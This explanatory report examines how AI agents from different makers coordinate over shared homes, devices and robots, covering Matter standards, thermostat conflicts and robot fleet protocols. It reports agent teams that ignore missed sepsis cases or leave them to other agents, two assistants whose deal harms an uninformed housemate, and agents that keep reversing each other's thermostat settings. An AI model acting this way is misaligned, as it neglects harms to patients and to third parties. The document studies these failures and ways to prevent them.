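Agents can fail together even when they all serve the same employer. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

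No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% means treating at least 27, so the lowest possible average is

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. One agent working alone usually favoured safety. A team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, caught fewer cases. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

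Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents finished their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole. Agents that noticed missed cases often ignored them or said another agent should handle them.

Across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to four points. The link with these behaviours was weaker for the news task. A Claude model labelled the behaviours. It had access to each run's outcome, but had to quote evidence for each label.

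Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, added 26 percentage points to the share of cases caught, compared with an ordinary team. A written safety specification from the manager alone added 15 points, and the two measures together added 32.

In a mixed home, this remedy depends on permissions. A safety lead could check whether the heater, the oven and the car charger are safe to run together, but it would need to see all three and be able to switch them off, which their makers may not allow. If the household hasn't named a lead, each agent may leave the combined load for another agent to handle.

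### An office market and a shared teammate

In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees in its San Francisco office an agent each for a week. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling*, Claude interviewed the employees, then listed their belongings for sale, haggled and closed deals on Slack without human help. Each person had $100 to spend. Anthropic writes in *Project Deal* that it wanted to know whether agents could work out what people wanted, and whether stronger models would get better deals.

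The goods and money were real, but buying a colleague's bicycle is easier than sharing a meeting room. Either side can walk away from a sale no worse off, and the deal rarely affects anyone else. The agents also all came from Anthropic.

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Google researchers studied the opposite arrangement, a single agent that served as a teammate to several groups. They report that the agent disrupted unwritten rules about how colleagues work together and raised questions about whom to trust and who was in charge. So people who share one agent still have to decide whose wishes come first.

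### Two assistants, three residents and one car

Suppose Ana and Ben, the flat's two residents, have assistants from different companies. Carla moves in without an assistant. The three share a car, and the table shows how much each person would value having it at different times of the weekend.

| | Saturday morning | Saturday afternoon | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, with an assistant | 10 | 4 | 3 |
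| Ben, with an assistant | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Carla, without one | 2 | 9 | 0 |

Ana's assistant writes to Ben's and asks for Saturday morning. Ben would like the same slot, but his assistant accepts the afternoon in return for a promise that Ben gets first choice next weekend. The assistants enter both bookings in the household calendar. The deal is worth 10 to Ana and 6 to Ben, or 16 together, and no other split gives them a higher total.

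Carla, who wanted to visit her father in hospital on Saturday afternoon, is left with Sunday, when the hospital doesn't allow visitors. If Ben had taken Sunday, he would have lost 1 point and Carla would have gained 9, raising the total from 16 to 24. The assistants never considered this because neither had information about Carla's plans. Although neither assistant meant to harm her, their deal is collusion by the definition used for sellers, because it benefits two parties at a third person's expense.

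People without an agent aren't always at a disadvantage. In the road experiment, people had shorter journeys than the agents because they could see where the traffic was and avoid it. Carla can't do the same if the assistants fill the calendar before she looks at it.

Carla could write her hospital visit in the calendar early, which would help if the assistants treat a handwritten entry as a firm booking. A rule in the calendar itself would protect her better if it kept every booking provisional until all three residents had replied or a day had passed. Such a rule works like the check that made agents read their messages before ordering food, and it applies to both companies' assistants without changing either. The assistants would also have to ask Carla directly, perhaps by text message, instead of guessing what she wants.

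Ben needs protection too. A2A can transmit the promise about next weekend but can't make Ana's assistant keep it, and the assistant may lose its record of the promise after an update. If the promise is in the shared calendar as a provisional booking in Ben's name, all three residents can see it, and Carla can object before it becomes final.

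## What Matter lets several controllers see and change

Ana's and Ben's assistants can exchange messages only if both companies support a protocol such as A2A, but both assistants can switch the same hall lamp on and off. Each may notice what the other has done to it. If the lamp uses Matter, that standard largely determines what they can notice and change.

The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, publishes the Matter standard so that products from different makers work together. According to the Matter Handbook, the first version came out in November 2022 and covered lights, plugs, locks, thermostats, blinds, sensors and media devices. Later versions added household appliances, car chargers, heat pumps and cameras. Matter products were in millions of homes by late 2024, according to the alliance's *Matter 1.4 Enables More Capable Smart Homes*.

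### Devices, controllers and fabrics

A controller is an app, hub or assistant with permission to control devices. Home Assistant, which makes open-source home automation software, lists Google's Nest products, Apple's HomePod speakers, Samsung's SmartThings Station and some newer Amazon Echo devices as examples. Matter doesn't define a separate role for AI agents, so an agent's command looks like one from a phone app or a timer.

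The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.0 Core Specification* (2022) defines a fabric as a group of devices and controllers that communicate and share a root of trust, which means they all accept certificates from the same authority. A company such as Apple or Google often runs that authority. Messages within a fabric are encrypted, and a device ignores commands from controllers without a valid certificate.

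Matter Handbook's *The Fabric* explains how a device joins. Suppose Ana buys the hall lamp:

1. She scans the code on the lamp with her phone app.
2. The app checks that the lamp is a certified Matter product.
3. The lamp creates two linked cryptographic keys. It sends the public key to the app and keeps the private one.
4. The app sends the public key to the platform's certificate authority, which issues a certificate with an identity number for the lamp.
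5. The app installs that certificate on the lamp, along with the authority's own certificate.

The lamp can repeat this with Ben's platform and then hold a certificate for each platform. In a *Matter* article on the standard's identifiers, Sovani gives the example of a light bulb in this position and points out that its two platforms don't know about each other.

### A lamp and a door lock

Matter divides a device's features into groups called clusters. A cluster can have attributes, which hold the device's current state; commands, which request an action; and events, which record that something happened.

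| | Hall lamp | Front-door lock |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | On or off, brightness | Locked or unlocked |
| Commands | Turn on, turn off, change brightness | Lock, unlock |
| Events | None for switching or dimming | Lock operated, attempt failed, users or codes changed |

The lamp's entries follow the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.2 Application Cluster Specification* (2023), in which the clusters for switching and dimming have attributes and commands but no events.

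A controller can read an attribute whenever it needs to, or subscribe to it and have the device report changes. Suppose Ben's assistant subscribes to the lamp and the door lock. When Ana's assistant turns off the lamp, the lamp sets its on/off attribute to "off" and reports the new value to Ben's assistant. When Ana's assistant locks the door, the lock reports its new state and also sends an event.

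The difference matters if Ben's assistant loses its connection for an hour. An attribute holds only the latest value, so if someone turns the lamp on and off again during that hour, the assistant will later see only that the lamp is off. The lock can keep recent events, which the assistant can read after it reconnects.

### Access lists and four privileges

Each device checks an access control list before it answers a request. The Matter SDK, the software kit for building Matter products, describes four fields in each entry: the privilege it grants, how the requester proves its identity, which controllers it applies to, and which parts of the device it covers. *Proxy View Value*, from matter.js, an open-source version of Matter, reproduces the specification's wording on what each privilege allows.

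| Privilege | What it adds |
|---|---|
| View | Reading attributes and events |
| Operate | Using the device's main function, such as turning on the lamp |
| Manage | Changing lasting settings, such as whether the lamp comes on after a power cut |
| Administer | Reading and changing the access list |

Each privilege includes the ones above it in the table. A household could therefore let an energy-saving agent read the lamp's state but not switch it on or off, if the platform's app offers that choice.

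Belonging to a fabric doesn't give a controller access to everything on it. In *Matter controller permissions after device commissioning*, a developer reports that after adding a product through Apple's Home app, other devices on the same fabric rejected the product's attempts to read or change them. The developer concluded that the product needed View and Operate privileges in those devices' access lists. An independent company's agent may therefore depend on Apple or another platform owner for permission to see what is happening in the home.

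Each fabric also has its own access list. Ana's platform can use its list to limit a controller on Ana's fabric, but that list can't stop Ben's assistant from switching the lamp through Ben's fabric. A rule such as "only one assistant controls the hall lamp after midnight" would have to come from outside these lists.

### What one assistant can learn about another

A device has the same attributes and events on every fabric it belongs to, as the Matter Handbook explains. If Ben's assistant has the View privilege, it can see the result of a command from Ana's assistant. Whether it can tell where the command came from depends on the device.

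matter.js' *Body of the DoorLock lockOperation event* gives the fields for a lock event in version 1.3 of the specification. They include the type of operation, its source (such as a keypad or a remote command), the user, the fabric and the controller that sent the command. The last three can be empty, for instance when someone turns the lock by hand. matter.js' *Body of the DoorLock lockOperationError event* lists the same fields for failed attempts, and matter.js' *Body of the DoorLock lockUserChange event* includes the fabric and controller for changes to users and codes.

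Here is what Ben's assistant could read during one evening:

| What happens | State it can see | Information about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant turns off the lamp | Off | None |
| Carla presses the button on the lamp | On | None |
| Ana's assistant locks the door | Locked | A remote command, with the numbers of Ana's fabric and controller |
| Carla enters her code | Unlocked | The keypad, with Carla's user number |

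The fabric number has meaning only on that lock. To find the company behind it, Ben's assistant can look up the number in the lock's list of fabrics, which includes a vendor identifier for each one. A screenshot in matter-smarthome's *Matter 1.6* shows such a list in Home Assistant, including Apple's entries. Google's *Payload* documents the fabric and controller fields for app developers, so at least one large platform makes them available outside its own software.

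Even this doesn't identify an agent. Ana might tap "lock" on her phone, set a timer or leave the decision to her assistant. The same hub may send the command in all three cases, and the event would then look the same.

The lamp could in principle report as much as the lock does, because it has to identify the controller that sent a command in order to check its access list. But its switching cluster has no event for publishing that information. The June 2026 version adds event history for security sensors, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's announcement, *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*, which mentions nothing similar for lamps.

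So if the lamp keeps going off while Ana is reading, her assistant can't tell whether to adapt to Ben's assistant, Carla or a timer Ana set herself. With the lock, it could at least tell which platform to respond to.

### Pairing each device with each platform

The oldest way to share a device is to pair it with each platform separately. LIFX, which makes smart lamps, describes the steps. To share a lamp with Ben, Ana opens the app that already controls it, chooses to share it and gets a new pairing code. Ben enters the code in his own app. They have to repeat these steps for each additional lamp.

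The work adds up quickly. Pairing the 52 devices of the smallest simulated home in *HomeLoop* with three platforms would take 156 set-ups.

A device can also join only a limited number of fabrics. Each must support at least five, but Apple Home uses two, according to matter-smarthome, because Apple synchronises accessories through iCloud Keychain. If a lamp supports only five and the household adds it to Apple Home, Google Home, Alexa and Home Assistant, it cannot join another. The electricity supplier's agent would then need access through one of those platforms, or the household would have to remove one.

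### Enhanced Multi-Admin

Enhanced Multi-Admin, introduced in Matter 1.4 in November 2024, would remove most of the repeated pairing. Ana needs to authorise the connection between her platform and Ben's only once. When she adds a lamp to her platform, the two fabrics exchange information about it and Ben's platform gains access automatically. MacRumors' *Matter 1.4 Brings Support for New Devices and Easier Integration* (2024) gives the example of a light or thermostat that appears in both Apple Home and Google Home without a second set-up.

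The fabrics remain separate, so each platform still takes up its own space on the device. Synchronising them lets Ben's platform see and control the lamp, but it doesn't add the sender's name to the lamp's on/off state.

### Joint Fabric

Joint Fabric, introduced in Matter 1.6, lets both platforms manage one shared fabric. It counts as a single fabric on each device, which can still belong to others. CableLabs, the cable industry's research organisation, suggests it for housemates, families, rented homes and technicians who need temporary access (*What Is Joint Fabric?*, 2026).

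One platform opens a short period for joining and provides a code, which the user enters in the other platform to join the two. The Matter SDK's *Joint Fabric Guide* demonstrates this with two sample platforms, each with its own lamp. The lamps' access lists grant access to any controller whose certificate carries a shared administrator tag, so a new administrator doesn't need a separate entry on every lamp.

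Before joining, each platform must verify which company runs the other platform and whether that platform has authority over its own fabric, according to specification text reproduced by matter.js. Like a signed A2A agent card, these checks don't show how a controller will behave.

In Joint Fabric, a common datastore lists the devices, administrators, groups and access permissions. One platform, called the anchor, holds the datastore, and its certificate authority certifies the other platforms. The matter.js library reproduces the datastore's design from Matter 1.5.1, in which Joint Fabric was still provisional.

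Suppose Ana's platform is the anchor and she adds another lamp. Her app gives it a certificate for the shared fabric, and the datastore lists it as pending until its set-up is complete. Ben's platform can then find the lamp in the datastore and control it without pairing. Permission changes also start as pending. The datastore sends them to the affected devices and marks each change as committed when the device accepts it. If a device is busy or doesn't reply, the datastore records the failure and tries again later.

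With three platforms and 52 devices, the household would need 52 set-ups and two invitations instead of 156 set-ups.

When Ana's and Ben's platforms share one fabric, the fabric number in a lock event no longer distinguishes them. The controller number can still distinguish them, and the datastore links each administrator's number to a name and a vendor. But only administrators can read the datastore, so it may be harder for a controller with lesser privileges to identify who locked the door.

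Joint Fabric also lets each platform manage all of the other's devices on the shared fabric, including any added later. CableLabs notes that an internet provider acting as an administrator would gain access to device types and live operating data from every Matter device, which it could use to develop new services, though residents might prefer to give it less access. CableLabs co-chaired the work on Joint Fabric, under Comcast, and represents companies that would benefit from that access.

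### When Ben moves out

If Ana and Ben paired their devices separately, the hall lamp keeps working on Ana's fabric after Ben leaves, even if he set it up first, because the two fabrics operate independently. But the lamp and every other device he paired also keep his certificate and access entries until someone removes them. If he leaves a hub behind, his assistant might still be able to switch off the lights.

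Under Enhanced Multi-Admin, each platform still has its own fabric, so the same credentials remain on the devices. Someone would also have to withdraw the authorisation for Ben's platform, or it could gain access to the next lamp Ana buys.

With Joint Fabric, Ana could remove Ben's platform from the shared fabric in one action and leave all the devices in place. CableLabs gives the example of a landlord whose equipment stays in the flat for the next tenant. If Ben's platform is the anchor, Ana's should take over that role before he unplugs his hub. According to the specification text reproduced in matter.js, the transfer needs the user's consent and can't start while the datastore is busy.

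### What homes could use by late 2026

Ordinary households could use few of these arrangements in 2026. In June, 19 months after the release of Enhanced Multi-Admin, matter-smarthome reported that no Matter platform synchronised its fabric with another company's. No later report of a platform doing so has surfaced.

A platform can support a new version of Matter without supporting every feature in it. Amazon's *What's New in Alexa-Enabled Smart Home* reports that Echo devices have supported Matter 1.5 since March 2026. That version is newer than the one that introduced Enhanced Multi-Admin, yet Amazon's platform was among those that weren't synchronising in June.

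Joint Fabric faces the same obstacle because it is optional and both platforms must support it before they can merge. Companies can now certify products that use it, according to Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter multiple fabrics feature*, but certification doesn't oblige Apple, Google or Amazon to add it to their apps. In August, CableLabs was still planning changes to make Joint Fabric easier to adopt. Matter 1.6 was still the latest release at the start of December.

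For now, Ana and Ben would probably have to pair each device with both platforms. Their assistants could see the same lamp, but they would not share a list of the household's devices and controllers.

### States without reasons

Even with Joint Fabric, a household's controllers would share only devices and permissions, not plans. Suppose Ben has a migraine, and his assistant turns off the hall lamp and plans to turn it back on at eight. Ana's assistant can read that the lamp is off, but neither the lamp nor the datastore has a place to record the migraine or the plan. Some devices store schedules, so another controller may be able to read part of what will happen next, but not the reason for it.

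Ben's assistant could dim the lamp to 1% as a signal, but unless the two assistants had agreed what that meant, Ana's might misread it, as models misread the light in Cat and Dog. A message through A2A would be clearer.

Matter 1.6 makes one exception for thermostats, which can explain in a standard form why they didn't follow a suggested change.

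## Settling conflicting commands: thermostats at home, robots at work

Two agents that each follow sensible instructions can undo each other's work all evening, so it can make sense for a thermostat to reject a change. Suppose a comfort agent sets the heating to 22 °C whenever someone is home, and another company's energy agent sets it to 18 °C whenever electricity is expensive. Each agent checks the thermostat every five minutes and sends a command only if the setting differs from its own target. Electricity is expensive from 17:00 to 20:00, and Ana is home the whole time.

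| Time | Agent that checks | Setting it finds | Command it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | Comfort | 22 °C | None |
| 17:02 | Energy | 22 °C | 18 °C |
| 17:05 | Comfort | 18 °C | 22 °C |
| 17:07 | Energy | 22 °C | 18 °C |
| 17:10 | Comfort | 18 °C | 22 °C |

Each agent checks 12 times an hour, and from 17:02 every check leads to a command. The thermostat therefore receives 24 commands an hour, for a total of 72 by 20:00, when the comfort agent sends the last one.

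The setting is 22 °C for two minutes in every five and 18 °C for the other three, an average of 19.6 °C. That average depends only on when each agent checks the thermostat, not on any compromise between them. If the energy agent checked one minute after the comfort agent instead of two, the average would be 18.8 °C. With the room at 20 °C, a boiler that followed every change would start and stop 12 times an hour.

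If both agents checked at the same moment, only one would find the wrong setting each time, and the rate would fall to 12 commands an hour. If they subscribed to the thermostat's reports instead, each could reverse the other's change within seconds.

Neither company would find this problem by testing its own agent alone, and even together the agents don't clash when the flat is empty or electricity is cheap. Either agent could end the loop by giving up after a few reversals, but the other would then get its way for the rest of the evening, so each company has a reason to make its agent persist.

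### A heater that opens a window

Simple automation rules on different platforms have produced similar conflicts in real homes. For *Detecting and Handling IoT Interaction Threats in Multi-Platform Multi-Control-Channel Smart Homes* (2023), Chi, Zeng and Du installed devices and rules in two occupied homes and recorded a week of normal life. In one kitchen, a rule on IFTTT, a service that links apps and devices, turned on a heater whenever a sensor detected movement. The same movement triggered a rule on Samsung's SmartThings that turned the heater off if the room was above 72 °F (22 °C). The two rules clashed 214 times that week.

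Rules can also interact when they control different devices. In the same home, an Alexa rule turned on the heater at 18:00, and an IFTTT rule opened a window if the room got warmer than 75 °F (24 °C). The heater triggered the window opener in one of its seven runs.

An earlier checking tool, HomeGuard, had missed this possibility. The heater rule applied only when the home was not in energy-saving mode, and the window rule only when it was, so the tool concluded that one couldn't trigger the other. But a room takes time to warm up, and the mode can change in the meantime.

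In the second home, one platform turned on the living-room lights when the room got dark. Another turned them off when the room was bright and nobody was moving. The lights made the room bright enough to trigger the second rule, and the two rules formed a loop 12 times in the week.

Chi and colleagues chose the rules themselves and based some on examples from earlier research, so these counts don't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary homes. The rules were also fixed, whereas an AI agent might notice that something keeps reversing its changes and try another approach. But it might also start a chain of events that nobody could have found by reading a list of rules.

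### Searching for conflicts in advance

By 2018, researchers were building tools to find such conflicts before a household ran into them. *Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) used model checking, which searches a system's possible states for one that breaks a safety condition. A water valve that is open or closed and a sensor that is wet or dry have four combined states. Each added device multiplies that number, so homes with many devices are hard to check.

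One of their examples combines two useful apps. When there is a fire, the smoke-alarm app opens the water valve to supply the sprinklers. The leak-detection app then senses water and closes the valve.

*IoTSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) also used model checking and included device and connection failures. *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* described IoTMon, a tool that looked for chains of interactions that pass through physical conditions such as heat or light. *Scalable Analysis of Interaction Threats in IoT Systems* (Alhanahnah, Stevens and Bagheri, 2020) introduced IoTCOM, which covers both direct and physical links and can check SmartThings and IFTTT rules together.

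| Study | Sample | What the tool found |
|---|---|---|
| Celik and colleagues | 65 SmartThings apps, and 28 groups of apps | 9 apps broke safety conditions alone; 3 groups, with 17 apps between them, broke 11 conditions |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 150 SmartThings apps in 76 set-ups | 147 violations: 135 from apps interacting, 12 from failures |
| *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* | 185 SmartThings apps | 162 possible chains through the surroundings |
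| Alhanahnah and colleagues | 3,732 apps in 622 random bundles of six | 2,883 violations |

The totals aren't comparable, because each study defined a conflict differently. The random bundles may not resemble what any household would install. Alhanahnah and colleagues checked 30 of the bundles by hand and found that their tool had caught 95% of the real conflicts, but only 48% of its alarms were correct. Some false alarms arose because IFTTT used the same identifier for different functions of a phone, such as its volume and its Wi-Fi connection.

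A tool may correctly flag behavior that a resident wants. Celik and colleagues' tool flagged an app that sounded an alarm when a flood sensor detected no water. On a SmartThings forum, one user explained that he used his flood sensor this way at Christmas to find out when his trees needed watering.

All these tools read rules or program code. They would have little to check if a language model decided each evening what "comfortable" meant.

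### Language models as conflict checkers

Language models can also look for conflicts, but they need information about how the home works physically. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum that passes a motion sensor in the hall. One rule treats the movement as a sign that someone is home, and another then unlocks the front door, although no rule mentions both the vacuum and the lock.

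Marghalani and colleagues tested how well a model finds conflicts among 203 rules from 70 apartments. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of conflicts found and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.59 without a map of the devices and their physical effects and 0.79 with one. Adding worked examples raised the score to 0.95, but the examples barely helped without the map. The system also proposes repairs, which a person has to approve.

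Assistants from rival companies would rarely have such a map. Ben's assistant might list the flat's security camera and smart plug without recording that the plug powers the camera. If it turned off the plug at night to save energy, it would also turn off the camera.

### Four ways to settle the heating dispute

Finding a conflict doesn't settle it. The table compares four ways of doing so, using the dispute between 17:00 and 20:00.

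| Method | What happens to the heating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The last command wins | The setting changes 72 times | Rewards the agent that acts most often |
| One agent has fixed priority | It stays at 18 °C or 22 °C, whichever the higher-ranked agent wants | Ignores unusual circumstances |
| The thermostat decides | It follows the residents' preferences, with exceptions | Depends on how well the maker programmed it |
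| The agents negotiate | They might heat the flat before 17:00 and let it cool afterwards | Needs a common protocol and a way to break ties |

Most thermostats carry out whichever command arrives last. That suits a person turning a dial, who expects it to work. When two agents are set to keep different temperatures, it favours the one that checks the setting more often. If the comfort agent checked every minute and the energy agent every five, the energy agent's setting would last at most one minute in five. The energy agent's maker could then make it check more often too.

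Fixed priority stops the reversals if something blocks the lower-ranked agent's commands. In the home system that *S5-SHB Agent* (2026) describes, a safety agent always wins. A language model settles other conflicts, and if it fails, the system compares the agents' scores:

score = 0.6 × acceptance rate × (1 − 0.5 × conflict rate) + 0.4 × priority

Suppose the comfort agent has an acceptance rate of 0.9, a conflict rate of 0.8 and a priority of 0.6, for a score of 0.564. The energy agent has an acceptance rate of 0.8, a conflict rate of 0.2 and a priority of 0.5, for a score of 0.632. The energy agent wins despite its lower acceptance rate and priority because its conflict rate is much lower.

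A ranking that works for one conflict may be wrong for the next. Chi and colleagues tested two earlier systems that apply preset policies to the 11 rule pairings in their two homes. Each system handled only one pairing safely and as the residents wished. Their own system, a small computer between the devices and the platforms, offers the residents several solutions and enforces the one they choose. It handled all 11 pairings, but it delays commands by about half a second or more, and the home depends on that one computer.

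An agent can also settle conflicts between commands. Zhan, Li and colleagues (*HearthNet*, 2026) built a system in which one language-model agent must approve every change to a device. It issues a short-lived permit that names the agent, the device and the range of settings allowed. The software that controls the device rejects any command without a valid permit.

In their test, a resident said they were working from home, and the agents adjusted the lights. An evening routine then tried to dim them to 20%. The referee kept the existing lighting because the resident had asked for it, while the dimming was only scheduled. It resolved the conflict correctly in all five runs. The system also rejected all ten commands that relied on outdated information or invalid permits.

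The agents used models from Anthropic and Google, but one team designed their roles, and the test covered only four agents and about ten devices. An outside company's assistant might not request a permit. If it reached the thermostat through its own Matter fabric, the referee could not stop it.

The referee in *HearthNet* also relies on models that run in the cloud, so it would stop working if the internet connection failed. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) tests nine models as home agents and includes openly available ones because they can run inside the home during an outage.

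### How a thermostat can decline a suggestion

Matter 1.6 lets the thermostat settle the dispute itself, through a feature called Thermostat Suggestions. The Connectivity Standards Alliance describes a process with these steps:

1. An agent's platform suggests one of the thermostat's presets, such as "home" or "eco", for a limited time.
2. The thermostat checks the suggestion against the residents' preferences, recent changes and current conditions.
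3. It follows the suggestion or declines it.
4. If it declines, it gives an explanation in a standard form.

Suppose "home" means 22 °C and "eco" means 18 °C, and the residents have told the thermostat to protect savings when electricity is expensive. The evening might then go like this:

| Time | What happens | How the thermostat responds | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:02 | The energy agent suggests "eco" until 20:00 | Follows the suggestion | 18 °C |
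| 17:05 | The comfort agent suggests "home" until 23:00 | Declines, because the residents chose to protect savings | 18 °C |
| 18:10 | Ana feels cold and turns the dial to 21 °C | Makes the change | 21 °C |
| 18:12 | The energy agent suggests "eco" until 20:00 | Declines, because someone has just changed the setting by hand | 21 °C |
| 20:00 | The comfort agent suggests "home" until 23:00 | Follows the suggestion | 22 °C |

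The setting changes three times instead of 72, and Ana makes one of those changes. The explanation at 17:05 gives the comfort agent a reason to wait until 20:00. Even if the agent ignored the explanation and repeated its suggestion every five minutes, the thermostat could keep declining it.

Another thermostat might respond differently because, according to matter-smarthome, the standard sets out how to make and answer suggestions but leaves the decision logic to each manufacturer. If a thermostat protected a manual change for only five minutes, it would accept "eco" when the energy agent tried again at 18:17, and Ana would get cold again.

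Suggestions are also limited to presets, so the agents can't propose 19.5 °C unless a preset has that temperature. An older assistant that still sends direct commands could presumably restart the reversals. The feature covers only thermostats, so it wouldn't help if Ana's and Ben's assistants kept switching the same lamp on and off.

### Two robots and one corridor

Negotiation can produce solutions that neither agent would choose alone. For example, the heating agents could agree to warm the flat to 23 °C before 17:00 and then let it cool while electricity is expensive. But each would need to share its plans, which most home agents don't do.

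*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) compares direct negotiation, mediation and fixed procedures for language-model agents on a power grid. It points out that many traditional methods assume a coordinator that can see every agent's goals. Rival companies may not want to reveal those goals.

Robots from different makers can already share their plans through Open-RMF, a set of open specifications and software for buildings with several robot fleets. The Open Source Robotics Foundation's *RMF Core Overview* explains how Open-RMF handles traffic. Each fleet connects through a program called a fleet adapter, which translates between the maker's software and the common system.

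Suppose a delivery robot and a cleaning robot from different makers are about to enter a narrow hospital corridor from opposite ends:

1. Both fleets report where they expect their robots to be and when. A shared schedule holds these plans and updates them after delays or route changes.
2. The schedule's software compares the planned paths, finds that the robots would meet in the corridor at 10:04, and notifies both fleets.
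3. Each fleet submits its preferred route and an alternative that makes room for the other. The cleaning robot could wait 40 seconds, or the delivery robot could take a detour that adds 90 seconds.
4. A separate program, the judge, chooses between the combined plans and tells both fleets which routes to follow. If its rule is to minimise total delay, the cleaning robot waits.

Fleets can often avoid the last two steps by planning around the routes already on the schedule. The company that installs the system supplies the judge and can choose a different rule, such as always favouring a robot with an urgent task. That robot can then force a negotiation by deliberately adding a conflicting route.

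Fleet adapters also handle shared equipment. According to OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the adapter must determine when a robot needs a door opened and send the command. It can call lifts too.

How well this works depends on how much control each maker allows:

| Type of fleet | What Open-RMF can do | Effect on other fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | See the robots' status and choose their paths | Allows the most efficient traffic |
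| Traffic light | See their status, pause them and let them continue | Allows robots to take turns in corridors and lifts |
| Read only | See their status | Other fleets have to avoid them |
| No interface | Nothing | Robots are likely to block one another |

A shared space can have at most one read-only fleet. Two such fleets would not make way for each other, and OSRF warns that avoiding deadlock would be nearly impossible. Home assistants that share a lamp have a similar problem, because Matter has no way for one assistant to ask another to wait.

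Open-RMF relies on negotiation partly because a single controller isn't always practical. ROSCon's *The State of Open RMF* notes that different robots may come with their own fleet-management software and that different companies may install and maintain them.

If the shared schedule fails, the robots can keep working. In *Traffic schedule node functionality and its fail over*, a user reports that robots started new tasks while the schedule was switched off. A developer replied that this was expected, because assigning tasks and controlling robots don't depend on the schedule. But without it, the fleets would no longer be warned of conflicts with one another.

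### One controller for every robot

VDA 5050, a German industry standard, instead puts one central system in charge of robots from several makers. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) calls this system the fleet control. The fleet control assigns jobs, manages traffic and battery charging, resolves deadlocks and communicates with doors and lifts. The robots carry out its orders and continuously report their status.

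An order describes a route as a series of points and the paths between them. The fleet control can release part of the route and hold back the rest. In the hospital corridor, it could let the delivery robot through while the cleaning robot waited at its last released point, before the entrance. The two makers' software wouldn't need to exchange proposals. If a robot lost its connection, it would continue to the last point the fleet control had released.

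This works well if one organisation can give every robot orders. The standard doesn't specify how to choose routes or which robot should go first, so two fleet-control products could settle the same conflict differently. The standard also used to suit robots on fixed routes better than those that find their own way. In April 2026, VDA (2026) released version 3.0, the first to take account of the main features of freely navigating robots. These robots can now share their planned paths with the fleet control.

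A home could work the same way if every assistant sent its requests to one hub and only the hub could command the devices. Ana and Ben would then have to persuade at least one company to let a competitor's hub override its assistant.

A workplace can combine central control with negotiation. In *Vda5050*, a 2021 discussion among Open-RMF developers, one developer suggests writing a fleet adapter that acts as the central controller for VDA 5050 robots. Open-RMF would treat these robots as a traffic-light fleet, which it could pause when another maker's robot needed a corridor, without having to plan their routes.

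## Telling coordination from coincidence

When one controller directs a whole fleet, nobody has to guess why two robots took turns. A flat has no such controller. Suppose Ana's assistant turns down the study heater soon after 17:00 on most weekdays, and Ben's assistant does the same with the bedroom heater. The assistants may be coordinating, or they may only be following the same energy tariff.

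Even a close match between two assistants' behavior is weak evidence of coordination. If electricity is expensive on half of all evenings, and each assistant turns its heater down on 90% of expensive evenings and 10% of cheap ones, ignoring the other assistant, they will do the same thing on any evening with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If each instead turned its heater down on a random half of evenings, they would match only 50% of the time. The whole difference is due to the tariff. Two apps that came with the same default bedtime setting would match even more closely.

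Agents may also act alike because their models learned from similar material. Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence of this, so researchers look at mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Having the same maker raised this rate by only about two percentage points, and more accurate models had more similar errors. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people.

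Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. If two models accept false claims at rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√[p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)]

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At those correlations, two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 4.2% of the claims if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families. If their errors were independent, they would both accept only 1%.

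### Four tests

A household or a researcher can look for coordination in four ways:

1. Cut the suspected channel and see whether the match disappears.
2. Change what one agent does at random times and watch the others.
3. Replace one agent with a partner that somebody else made independently.
4. Shuffle the records many times to see how much matching chance alone produces.

Cutting the channel works best if nothing else changes. Abrahamsson and colleagues did this by giving the agents private stores. In another control, they removed the store, but that also removed part of the instructions and three of the agents' four actions. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem with blanking out messages. A neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages it used to receive were useless. Replacing the messages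 with realistic but unrelated ones is a fairer test.

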